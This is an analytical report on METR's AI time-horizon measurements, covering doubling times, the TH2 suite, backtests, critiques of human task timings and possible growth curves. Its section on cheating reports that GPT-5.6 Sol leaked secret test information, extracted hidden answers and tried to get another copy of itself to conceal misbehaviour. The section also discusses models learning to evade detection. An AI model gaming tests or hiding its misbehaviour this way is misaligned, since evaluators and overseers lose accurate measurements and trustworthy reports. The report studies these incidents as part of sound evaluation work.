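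Even so, a lower bound is enough to show that a model is above a trend line. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the published trend predicted a horizon of 3.8 hours and the four-month line predicted 10.1 hours. If the true value is at least 16 hours, Mythos Preview is above both, and the missing upper limit affects only the size of the gap. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, and 407 days separate the two releases, so the doubling time between them would be at most 102 days.

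METR's central estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is itself uncertain. The low end of Opus 4.6's interval is about 40% of its estimate. If Mythos Preview's interval is proportionally as wide, its low end is around seven hours, which is above the published trend but below the four-month line. The estimate is therefore good evidence against a seven-month doubling time but weak evidence against a four-month one.

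Critics argued that the intervals had become too wide to be useful. A LessWrong post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that the test could not separate models with obvious differences in ability. It cited GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were released 15 months apart but have substantially overlapping intervals. The criticism is fair for short stretches of the chart, but the overlap slightly overstates the problem because both models were tested on the same tasks.

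### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, responded to the alarm over the Mythos Preview result. Marcus called the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that the model had "broken" the graph a red herring. He argued that the suite runs out of tasks only at a 50% success rate, and still has plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. He considered 50% an arbitrary and low bar because he saw reliability as the main weakness of generative AI.

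The 80% figures support his point about headroom. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is about a tenth as long as the longest tasks, so METR can still measure it. It is also slightly shorter than the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Extending the fitted curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about 27 minutes. METR did not publish that number, and the curve fits very short tasks poorly, but it shows how far a model with a "16-hour horizon" is from completing 16-hour tasks reliably.

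Mythos Preview's time horizon is roughly four times the published trend at either a 50% or an 80% success rate, because its 50% horizon is 5.6 times its 80% horizon, close to the ratio of about five for earlier models. The 80% horizon has also grown quickly, from 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 (on TH1.1, before the correction) to more than four times that for Mythos Preview less than five months later. The 80% figures are no more exact than the 50% ones. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

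Marcus also pointed out that nobody has data at 95% or 99% reliability, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. METR expects the same trend at higher reliability but has not measured it. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

How much reliability matters depends on whether someone checks the work. One reader replied to Marcus that a 50% success rate is very valuable when a person reviews each result and discards the failures, but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. Even if the trend is real, it may provide little information about the second case.

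He also pointed out that the tasks are all software work and last a day or two at most, while engineers oversee projects that take months or years. He suspected that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and verification, and less from larger models. If so, the horizons would still be correct, since METR measures a model together with its scaffold, but they would be a poor guide to the gains from further scaling.

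### How cheating changed the estimates

By June 2026, the treatment of cheating mattered more to time-horizon estimates than the choice of curve. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its findings from testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a version it called "railfree", and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, its simple scaffold in which the agent alternates between reasoning and using tools.

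In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thought the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks could also affect how often a model cheats.

It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
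|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five working years. Counting the runs as successes gives a horizon nine times as long as the longest task in the suite. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared this to a bathroom scale that adds thousands of pounds when you put on boots.

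Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible of the three methods, although, as with o3, it can make the estimated horizon too short or too long. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

On the date of METR's report, the published trend stood at 4.9 hours and the four-month line at 15.9 hours. Sol's time horizon is 0.7 times the four-month line by the standard method and at least 17 times that line by the most generous one, so it can't help anyone choose between the lines. METR concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so using Sol as evidence for the trend would be circular.

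OpenAI's earlier models show the sensitivity growing:

| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (TH1) | 2 h 45 min | 3 h 48 min | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.4 (TH1.1) | 5.7 h | 13 h | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (TH1.1) | 11.3 h | over 270 h | over 24 times |

If the cheating runs had counted as successes, GPT-5.4 would have overtaken Opus 4.6 as the record-holder and moved from 0.7 to 1.6 times the four-month line. Sol's higher rate of cheating explains part of the jump in the last row. The suite's ceiling probably explains much of the rest, since a few extra passes on the longest tasks can greatly lengthen the horizon, as the Opus 4.5 result showed.

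Fewer detected cases of cheating in a future model would not necessarily mean that it cheated less. OpenAI had reported incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. A model that hid its cheating better would receive a longer time horizon on METR's test.

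### The models METR never placed on the chart

TH1.1 has no time horizons for models released after April 2026. METR's chart also lacks Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, which METR listed in May as recent models it had not yet measured. METR rejected three estimates for Sol. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released in September, after METR had stopped adding models.

When METR fits its trend line, it leaves out any model with a measured 50% horizon above 16 hours. Malo and colleagues followed the same rule, so they calculated their 129-day doubling time without Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 is the last record-holder in the fit.

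Because of the gap, this suite cannot show whether progress slowed or sped up further after April. METR did not have longer tasks ready until November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues presented a replacement suite.

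## The second task suite of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from TH2, the suite it built to replace TH1.1. TH2 adds open-ended tasks that call for judgement, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Press reports said that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had a horizon of about a working week. Models still did worse than people on the judgement tasks.

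In METR's post, Kinniment and colleagues present the results as evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR had concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

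### Tasks long enough for the models to fail

On TH1.1, METR could not measure horizons above 16 hours, because the suite had too few tasks that the strongest models usually failed. The logistic formula shows how much longer the new tasks had to be. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, one working week, and a slope of 0.8, about the same as Claude Mythos Preview's. Its predicted success rates are:

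| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 78% |
| 30 hours | 56% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours (about a working month) | 25% |
| 400 hours (ten working weeks) | 14% |

The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, so this agent would pass more than half of the tasks at every length in the suite. METR would need tasks of a month or more to see it fail most of the time.

Tasks of that length are expensive to time, so METR has to estimate how long many of them take. In the new post, Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimates and human timing in one appendix and diagnostics for the time-horizon fit in another. They also model a second index, MCI, and describe it in a separate appendix.

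Who gets timed on each task can also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found METR's doubling times robust, but he could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, because strong workers finish sooner. The horizons of the newest models would then be too short, and growth would look slower than it was. He asked METR for the data needed to check. The problem could be worse on tasks that take weeks, since few people can do them at all.

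No one knows, either, whether difficulty for AI keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of human time on tasks this long, as METR's curve assumes. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed TH1.1 and found a flat stretch in that relationship between 2 and 30 minutes. They used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of passes and failures, and a flexible curve called a spline to convert human time into difficulty. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

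The flat stretch makes going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If there is a similar stretch between 30 hours and several weeks, a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in the measured horizon. If the longest tasks are unusually hard for AI, the horizon would grow more slowly than ability. Nguyen and Fithian therefore advised reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a suite adds longer tasks.

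### The 3.6-month doubling time

The 3.6-month doubling time comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That is about 110 days, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The trend METR published in March 2025 has a doubling time of 212 days, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, both give four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four months is closer to the trend METR later measured using models released since 2023. This error makes the new result look like a small change.

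When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January, it calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure of 110 days implies faster growth than the first fit and slower growth than the second. A comparison is informative about whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026 only if the two fits cover the same period.

The drop from 131 days to 110 is 16%, smaller than the 21% drop that came with the move from TH1 to TH1.1. The later drop could therefore come from the new tasks, the new models or both. Running the same models on both suites would help separate the two effects, as it did in January.

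METR's interval for the earlier fit's 131-day doubling time was 107 to 161 days. If the interval around 110 days is proportionally as wide, it runs from about 90 to 135 days, though this is rough scaling and not a METR estimate. That range includes a four-month doubling time and nearly reaches the 89-day one, but a seven-month doubling time is far outside it.

### GPT-6 Astra against the earlier lines

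According to The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The table counts this as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, because 50% is METR's usual headline measure. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September 2026, 556 days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each line starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour on TH1.1. Adding much longer tasks should change that starting point very little, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail nearly all of them.

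| Line | Doubling time | Predicted horizon on 3 September 2026 | Ratio for a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trend | 212 days | 6.2 h | 6.5 |
| TH1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 19 h | 2.1 |
| Four-month line | 122 days | 24 h | 1.7 |
| TH2, as reported | 110 days | 33 h | 1.2 |
| TH1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 76 h | 0.5 |

Astra's 40-hour horizon is more than six times the value on the published trend, which would not reach 40 hours until March 2028. But it is almost exactly halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the four-month and 89-day lines, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

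"About a working week" is a rounded figure that could mean anything from 30 to 60 hours. Across that range, the time horizon is 4.9 to 9.7 times the value on the published trend, 1.3 to 2.5 times the value on the four-month line, and 0.4 to 0.8 times the value on the 89-day line.

Errors in the human times could matter more. An error that affects every task equally would not change the ratios, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would change too. But if only the times for the new long tasks were wrong, by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for unusually fast or slow workers, Astra's true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range runs from below the four-month line to above the 89-day line. Even 17 hours is 2.8 times the published trend, though, and Astra would be on that trend only if METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of more than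 six.

Astra also changes which companies were ahead of the faster, four-month trend. In the spring, only Anthropic's models were well above it, while OpenAI's horizon had stayed just below six hours since December. The next table gives the doubling time from each of several earlier models to Astra, if Astra's horizon is 40 hours.

| Starting model | Horizon on TH1.1 | Days to Astra's release | Implied doubling time |
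|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 h | 556 | 104 days |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 392 | 113 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 283 | 93 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 210 | 121 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 182 | 65 days |

The estimate of GPT-5's time horizon predates METR's March correction and is probably a little too long. The step from GPT-5 to Astra, both OpenAI models, gives a doubling time of 113 days, close to the reported trend. So the flat stretch at OpenAI between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 looks like a pause between larger gains. The last row gives a very fast doubling time because it starts at the end of that pause, so it is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

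The step from Opus 4.6, the last record-holder in METR's TH1.1 trend line, is the best check on whether progress slowed after the old suite reached its limit. It implies a doubling time of about four months, which shows no sign of a stall. Opus 4.6's interval, from 5 to 66 hours, is too wide to tell whether the pace became slightly slower or slightly faster.

How many long tasks would settle the choice between the faster lines? For a logistic curve whose slope β is known, and n independent tasks close to the model's horizon, the standard error of ln h is roughly

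2 / (β × √n)

With β at 0.8, the standard error of the log horizon is 2.5 / √n. The four-month line is below a 40-hour horizon by a factor of 1.7, so excluding it at the 95% level requires 1.96 × 2.5 / √n to be less than ln 1.7, or 0.53. That would take about 85 tasks (rough arithmetic, not a METR estimate). With 31 tasks, the number TH1.1 had above eight hours, the interval would extend by a factor of 2.4 in each direction. At METR's minimum tester pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on each of 85 week-long tasks would cost $170,000, and many attempts would fail.

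Longer tasks solve only part of the cheating problem that kept METR (2026) from determining GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June. Counting Sol's cheating runs as successes gave an extreme horizon partly because TH1.1's tasks only went up to about 30 hours, and longer tasks should reduce that part of the effect. The rest of the effect depends on how often models cheat and how often METR catches them.

### The judgement tasks

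A test suite of coding problems favours work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review called the central question how far progress on these "verifiable" tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Companies train models on verifiable tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Code tests and checkable mathematical answers make scoring quick and easy. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction is good, so there is little to train on.

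METR therefore included tasks AI researchers do that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reported that METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the time horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 should pass 95% of one-hour tasks and 78% of eight-hour ones. If designing an evaluation were an ordinary eight-hour task, the chance of five independent attempts all failing would be about 1 in 2,000. The time a task takes a human therefore does not predict a model's success on this kind of work the way it does on METR's coding tasks.

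The results may overstate the gap somewhat. A design judged "not useful" may still be a near miss that saves a researcher time. METR's researchers also design evaluations for a living and know which ideas they have already tried. The models may not have had that context, and people without it would probably have struggled too, as METR's contractors did on METR's own code. This objection applies less to the philosophy task, where the models were compared with humans doing the same work.

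The effect on METR's headline number would depend on how many tasks that call for judgement went into the fit. In an invented example, an agent passes 95% of one-hour verifiable tasks and 50% of 40-hour ones. A fixed share of the tasks at each length calls for judgement, and the agent fails all of those.

| Share of judgement tasks | Passes at 1 hour | Passes at 40 hours | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
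| None | 95% | 50% | 40 h |
| One in ten | 86% | 45% | 28 h |
| One in five | 76% | 40% | 15 h |
| One in three | 63% | 33% | 5 h |

The same agent can have a horizon of a week or five hours, depending on the mix of tasks. The growth rate is less sensitive to the mix. If an older agent with a one-hour horizon failed the same share of tasks, its horizon would shrink by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would change only if newer models started to pass the judgement tasks, or if the share of judgement tasks varied with task length. So the judgement results weaken claims such as "AI can do a week of a researcher's work" much more than they weaken the measured doubling time.

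The results also fit Thomas Kwa's guess, after the o3 results, that horizons would grow unusually fast only on well-defined tasks. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is within the three to four months he expected for such tasks. The results do not test the slower growth he expected on realistic work, because poor performance at one date shows how far behind the models are but not how quickly they are catching up.

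Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that much more work was needed to understand them fully. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that any test a computer can score selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work, so METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on the job. He credited METR with understanding this gap and trying to close it, including in the new report.

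Epoch AI ran a separate test in November, with similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both this test and METR's evaluation-design task measured models against the needs of a single organisation, so they are better evidence of what kind of work is still difficult than of how large the gap is across the economy.

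Two days before METR's post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents' success on internal research tasks depended heavily on the type of task as well as its length.

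## How far the later models lie above the earlier line

Every ratio so far starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a chance error in that model's score would shift them all. A backtest avoids this by fitting a line to only the earlier models, extending it, and comparing the later models with it. Malo and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026 as part of a study of whether customers will start building software instead of buying it.

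The analysis fitted the line to METR's TH1.1 horizons for frontier models released in 2023 and 2024, stopping before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code. All eight later frontier models had horizons above the line, and the median ratio of observed to predicted horizon was 3.6. The analysis concluded that the earlier trend had understated later progress on the benchmark, but did not conclude that progress would keep accelerating.

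### The ratios by model

The paper shows the ratios for individual models only in a chart, but they can be closely reconstructed from METR's published horizons. Seven models set records in 2023 and 2024: two versions of GPT-4 (3.5 and 3.6 minutes), GPT-4o (6), two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11 and 20), o1-preview (19) and o1 (38). A least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons gives a doubling time of 188 days. The median ratio for the next eight record-holders is 3.6, as in the paper.

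| Model | Measured horizon | 2023–24 line | Ratio to 2023–24 line | Ratio to published trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 31 min | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 121 min | 37 min | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 57 min | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 h | 83 min | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 85 min | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 90 min | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 111 min | 6.5 | 3.9 |
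| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 139 min | at least 6.9 | at least 4.2 |

The last column starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its median is about 2. The two lines have similar slopes, with doubling times of 188 and 212 days, so most of the gap between the columns comes from their starting heights. In February 2025 the 2023–24 line is at 31 minutes, about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon. The backtest counts that model's lead as progress above the line, while the last column includes it in the baseline.

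The line is low because the horizon barely moved between March and November 2023 and then grew tenfold by December 2024. A straight line fitted to a flat stretch followed by a steep one ends up below the last points. On that line, o1 would have a horizon of 23 minutes, but METR measured 38. The later models are therefore being compared with a line that was already too low when the fitting period ended.

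### Why METR could call 2025 growth consistent with the past

When METR announced TH1.1 in January 2026, it wrote that over the course of 2025 it had measured "a rate of increase consistent with historical trends". This need not conflict with the median ratio of 3.6, because METR was describing a growth rate in a series that starts in 2019, while Malo and colleagues were describing distances from a line that starts in 2023.

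A doubling time calculated over a long series changes little when the recent pace changes. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on TH1 in November 2025. That is 13 doublings in 2,475 days, or one every 189 days. If Opus 4.5's horizon had been half as long, the doubling time would be 205 days, which METR would also have rounded to seven months. Over the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the same halving would lengthen the doubling time from 115 days to 199. METR's full-series doubling time of 196 days is therefore weak evidence about the pace in 2025.

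METR's wording was also consistent with the uncertainty in each measurement. On TH1, the suite METR used throughout 2025, the published trend's prediction fell within the confidence interval of every model up to Opus 4.5. In the same announcement, METR reported the faster pace, a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

Both statements are accurate, but each depends heavily on its baseline. Almost any pace in 2025, except a standstill or extremely rapid growth, would have looked consistent with the seven-year series. The two-year line makes the later models look further ahead than a line with a better-placed start would. The ratios in the last column, around 2 for most models and 4 for the two strongest, are a fairer measure of how far the models pulled ahead after February 2025.

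### How strong the backtest is

All eight models lie above the line, but the definition of a frontier model made most of those results inevitable, because a model counts only if it beats the previous record. The 2023–24 line does not reach o1's 38 minutes until late April 2025, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to land above it. The line does not reach o3's 121 minutes until the end of February 2026, so the next five record-holders had to be above it too, and GPT-5's score guaranteed the same for Mythos Preview. The count therefore adds very little to what the size of the ratios shows.

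A forecast from seven scattered points is also imprecise. The 95% range for the doubling time runs from about 120 to 430 days, so the data from the earlier models alone are consistent with a doubling time of four months. For the release date of Opus 4.5, the same calculation predicts a horizon between 15 minutes and nearly eight hours, and the measured 4.9 hours is inside that range. Only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fall outside their ranges, both narrowly. These ranges come from a rough calculation that treats the models as independent.

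The eight later models aren't independent data points. Anthropic made four of them, OpenAI three and Google one. Each company builds on its previous model, and METR tested all eight on largely the same tasks.

METR also chooses which models to test and skips some releases. Leaving out weak models does not change a trend based only on record-setting models, and leaving out a strong one can only make the measured frontier too low. This selection alone therefore cannot have pushed the later models above the line.

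A model that falls short of the record adds no point below the line, so the only sign of a slowdown would be a long wait for the next record. The longest wait among the eight models was 113 days, between o3 and GPT-5, so there was no such sign before the measurements stopped in April 2026.

The record rule also slightly favours models that scored too high by chance. If three equally capable models had independent errors of a factor of two in each direction, the best of their three scores would be about a third too high on average. The true effect is smaller because much of the error is common to all models and the same selection also raised the record scores of 2023 and 2024. It is too small to explain ratios of 3 or more.

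The revision of the suite matters more. METR released TH1.1 in January 2026, after six of the eight later models had come out, and the new tasks lowered the GPT-4 horizons and raised GPT-5's. Nobody could have drawn the 2023–24 line in this form in February 2025. Repeating the calculation with METR's original TH1 horizons for the same seven early models gives a doubling time of 227 days and smaller ratios:

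| Model | Ratio on TH1 | Ratio on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

The later models are above the earlier line on both suites, but on the suite that existed when most of them came out, the typical lead is about a factor of two. Malo and colleagues say that model selection and changes in the task mix may have influenced the trend, and that their uncertainty bands don't include error from the choice of tasks.

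### Whether the straight line follows from the method

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, questioned whether the trend itself means much. It argued that METR's method produces a steady doubling time "almost tautologically", and that developers contribute to this by training on similar tasks.

The argument starts with the small number of tasks between one and four hours long, the range that frontier horizons moved through in 2025. The suite had only 14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Passing one or two of them would have lengthened its horizon a lot.

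Developers could easily supply those passes. The HCAST paper describes each task, and most of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. OpenAI has said that it targets such skills in its Codex models. The author worried that METR measures what companies are already working on, so its results may not carry over to other work, but did not accuse any company of training for METR's chart.

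In the last step, the author estimated each model's horizon from its overall pass rate and a fixed slope of 0.7, without information about which tasks it had passed. The estimates still formed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The author argues that if pass rates alone produce the trend, each additional solved task will extend it.

Suppose a test suite's tasks are spread evenly over ten doublings of length, from one minute to 1,024 minutes, and each model passes every task up to a certain length and none longer. A model that passes 60% of the tasks has a time horizon of 64 minutes, and one that passes 70% has a horizon of 128 minutes. Each additional ten percentage points doubles the horizon, so steady gains in score produce exponential growth in the horizon.

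But METR's calculation of a horizon uses no release dates. If the 70% model appears seven months after the 60% model, the horizon is on the published trend. If it appears after three months, growth is more than twice as fast, and if it takes two years, growth is much slower. One commenter on the post noted that whether a newly solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it. The method sets the units for measuring progress, but the slope, which the backtest examines, depends on how quickly developers produce better models.

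The choice of a logistic curve also mattered little. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replaced it with a deliberately crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another commenter assumed no particular curve and used only tasks near the 50% point, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. After these replies, the post's author leaned towards thinking the logistic fit did not matter, and wrote that breaking the trend would probably have required months without progress.

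Statistical work from 2026 partly supports the critics. Nguyen and Fithian found that a simple rescaling of their ability scores matched the logarithms of METR's frontier horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The horizon therefore ranks models much as an ordinary ability score would. Its unit comes from how long people take to complete the tasks, and the size of a ratio such as 3.6 depends on those times.

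It is also uncertain how much of the variation in model success human task times explain. In the thread, one reader recomputed the relationship between task length and success without the very short atomic actions. The slope hardly changed, but R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51. A member of the team that built the suite replied that a narrower range of lengths always lowers R², and that METR had added the short tasks partly for that reason. Human time still predicts which longer tasks models fail, but it explains only about half of the variation.

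Raw scores rose much less dramatically than horizons over the year. One commenter listed overall pass rates of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. That nine-point gain corresponds to a threefold rise in the horizon, and the commenter doubted that the models had become three times as capable. A reply from the METR side agreed that twice the horizon need not feel twice as good. A user would have to step in half as often but would need longer each time, so on tasks well beyond the agent's horizon, a doubling might speed up the work by only about 1.2 times. The backtest's ratios therefore shouldn't be read as ratios of usefulness.

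None of these replies addresses developers training on similar tasks, which the post's author came to regard as the more serious problem. If companies began to concentrate on software and machine-learning tasks in late 2024, the later models would have risen above the earlier line as they did even if their general ability had kept improving at its old pace. A backtest on a single suite cannot show whether the rise came from this training or from faster growth in general ability.

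### Whether the human times can be trusted

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin criticised METR's human data. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional network. About 140 people made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin considered it unscientific to generalise from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to all software engineers.

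He also objected that paying testers $50 to $100 an hour rewarded slow work. But the bonuses gave testers a reason to work quickly. A tester who succeeded received half the hourly rate times the average time all testers had spent on the task, and the fastest also received the full rate times that average. At $75 an hour, with an average of four hours, success earned $150 and being fastest another $300, while an extra hour of work earned $75. Working slowly would have paid off only for a tester with no hope of being fastest.

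He was also concerned that models may have seen public solutions in training. He matched 35 of the suite's 46 HCAST task families to METR's records and found that 11 had public solutions and 10 more had public tasks. But when METR later left out the public tasks, only Opus 4.6's horizon changed much.

METR accepts part of the criticism of the timings. On its time-horizon page, METR says that most testers attended a top-100 university and have about five years of relevant experience on average. It also concedes that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. This changes what a two-hour horizon means but does not affect the backtest, because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out of the ratios.

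METR also points to similar exponential trends in other domains. Witkin wrote in a reply to readers on Transformer that those measurements have many of the same faults, and that in many of them annotators guessed the human times. His objection weakens these trends as independent confirmation, but it does not explain why the results would all grow at a steady rate.

An error that grows with task length would be more damaging, because the longest tasks matter only for the later models. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes two such errors that work in opposite directions. The measured times for hard tasks are probably too short, because testers could give up on them, while the estimated times may be too long. No tester completed the contributor's own task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited, and both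 of them earned more if that number was higher. The contributor trusted the playtester's honesty but not estimates made this way.

TH1.1 relies on time estimates for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of those estimates were twice as long as they should be, the strongest models' horizons would shrink by roughly half at most, and Opus 4.6's horizon would still be about three times as long as the 2023–24 line predicts.

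## Whether the growth is faster than exponential

The record-holders since February 2025 are above the published trend, and the strongest of them are furthest above it. Either a steeper straight line or an upward-bending curve on METR's logarithmic chart could explain this. The two look much alike on the data so far, but their extrapolations differ greatly because each doubling on the bending curve takes less time than the one before.

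### Four possible shapes

Exponential growth has a single doubling time, D. With h₀ as the starting horizon and t as the time since then:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t / D)

The published trend has this shape. A broken exponential has one doubling time until some date b and a shorter one, D₂, after it. For dates later than b:

h(t) = h(b) × 2^((t − b) / D₂)

In superexponential growth, each doubling takes a fixed share less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, with r below 1, then n doublings take

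D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

However large n becomes, this sum never exceeds D / (1 − r), so the curve reaches an infinite horizon on a finite date. An S-curve instead has a ceiling, C:

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Well before its inflection point, at date m, an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. At m, the horizon is half the ceiling, and after that it gains fewer minutes each month.

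In the following invented example, all four curves start at 4 minutes in January 2023, about GPT-4's horizon, and reach 4.3 hours in January 2026, a little below Claude Opus 4.5's. The exponential doubles every 6 months. The broken exponential doubles every 12 months in 2023 and every 4.8 months after that. The superexponential curve's first doubling takes 7.7 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has a ceiling of 8.5 hours.

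| Shape | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 16 min | 64 min | 4.3 h | 17 h | 68 h |
| Broken exponential | 8 min | 45 min | 4.3 h | 24 h | 137 h |
| Superexponential | 12 min | 47 min | 4.3 h | 42 h | 1,450 h |
| S-curve | 20 min | 85 min | 4.3 h | 7 h | 8 h |

Up to January 2026, the curves differ by at most a factor of 2.4, which is close to METR's usual error for a single model. In January 2028, the highest curve is almost 180 times the lowest. The superexponential curve reaches infinity in May 2029.

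A dozen or so frontier models are too few to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. Halfway through the three years of shared history, the superexponential curve is a factor of 1.4 below the exponential. If 15 models are spread evenly over those years and typically miss the trend by a factor of 1.4, the curvature is only about one standard error from zero. By rough arithmetic, detecting it at the usual 95% level would take around 50 independent models.

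### METR's reasons for keeping the exponential

A quick calculation shows why the straight line and the hyperbola that METR tried in 2025 fitted poorly. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of 59 minutes six years later. Each curve drawn through those two points implies a horizon for GPT-4, which METR measured at 5.4 minutes on the original suite:

| Curve through GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Implied horizon for GPT-4 |
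|---|---|
| Straight line | 40 minutes |
| Exponential | 5.2 minutes |
| Hyperbola | 6 seconds |

METR fitted its curves to all the frontier models, so its numbers would differ somewhat. The hyperbola is an extreme case of superexponential growth. To pass through both points, it has to stay at a few seconds for most of the six years and then reach infinity about a day after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. Its failure is little evidence against a mild curve in which each doubling takes 5% less time than the last.

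Kwa and colleagues considered milder curves and decided against fitting them. One was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially:

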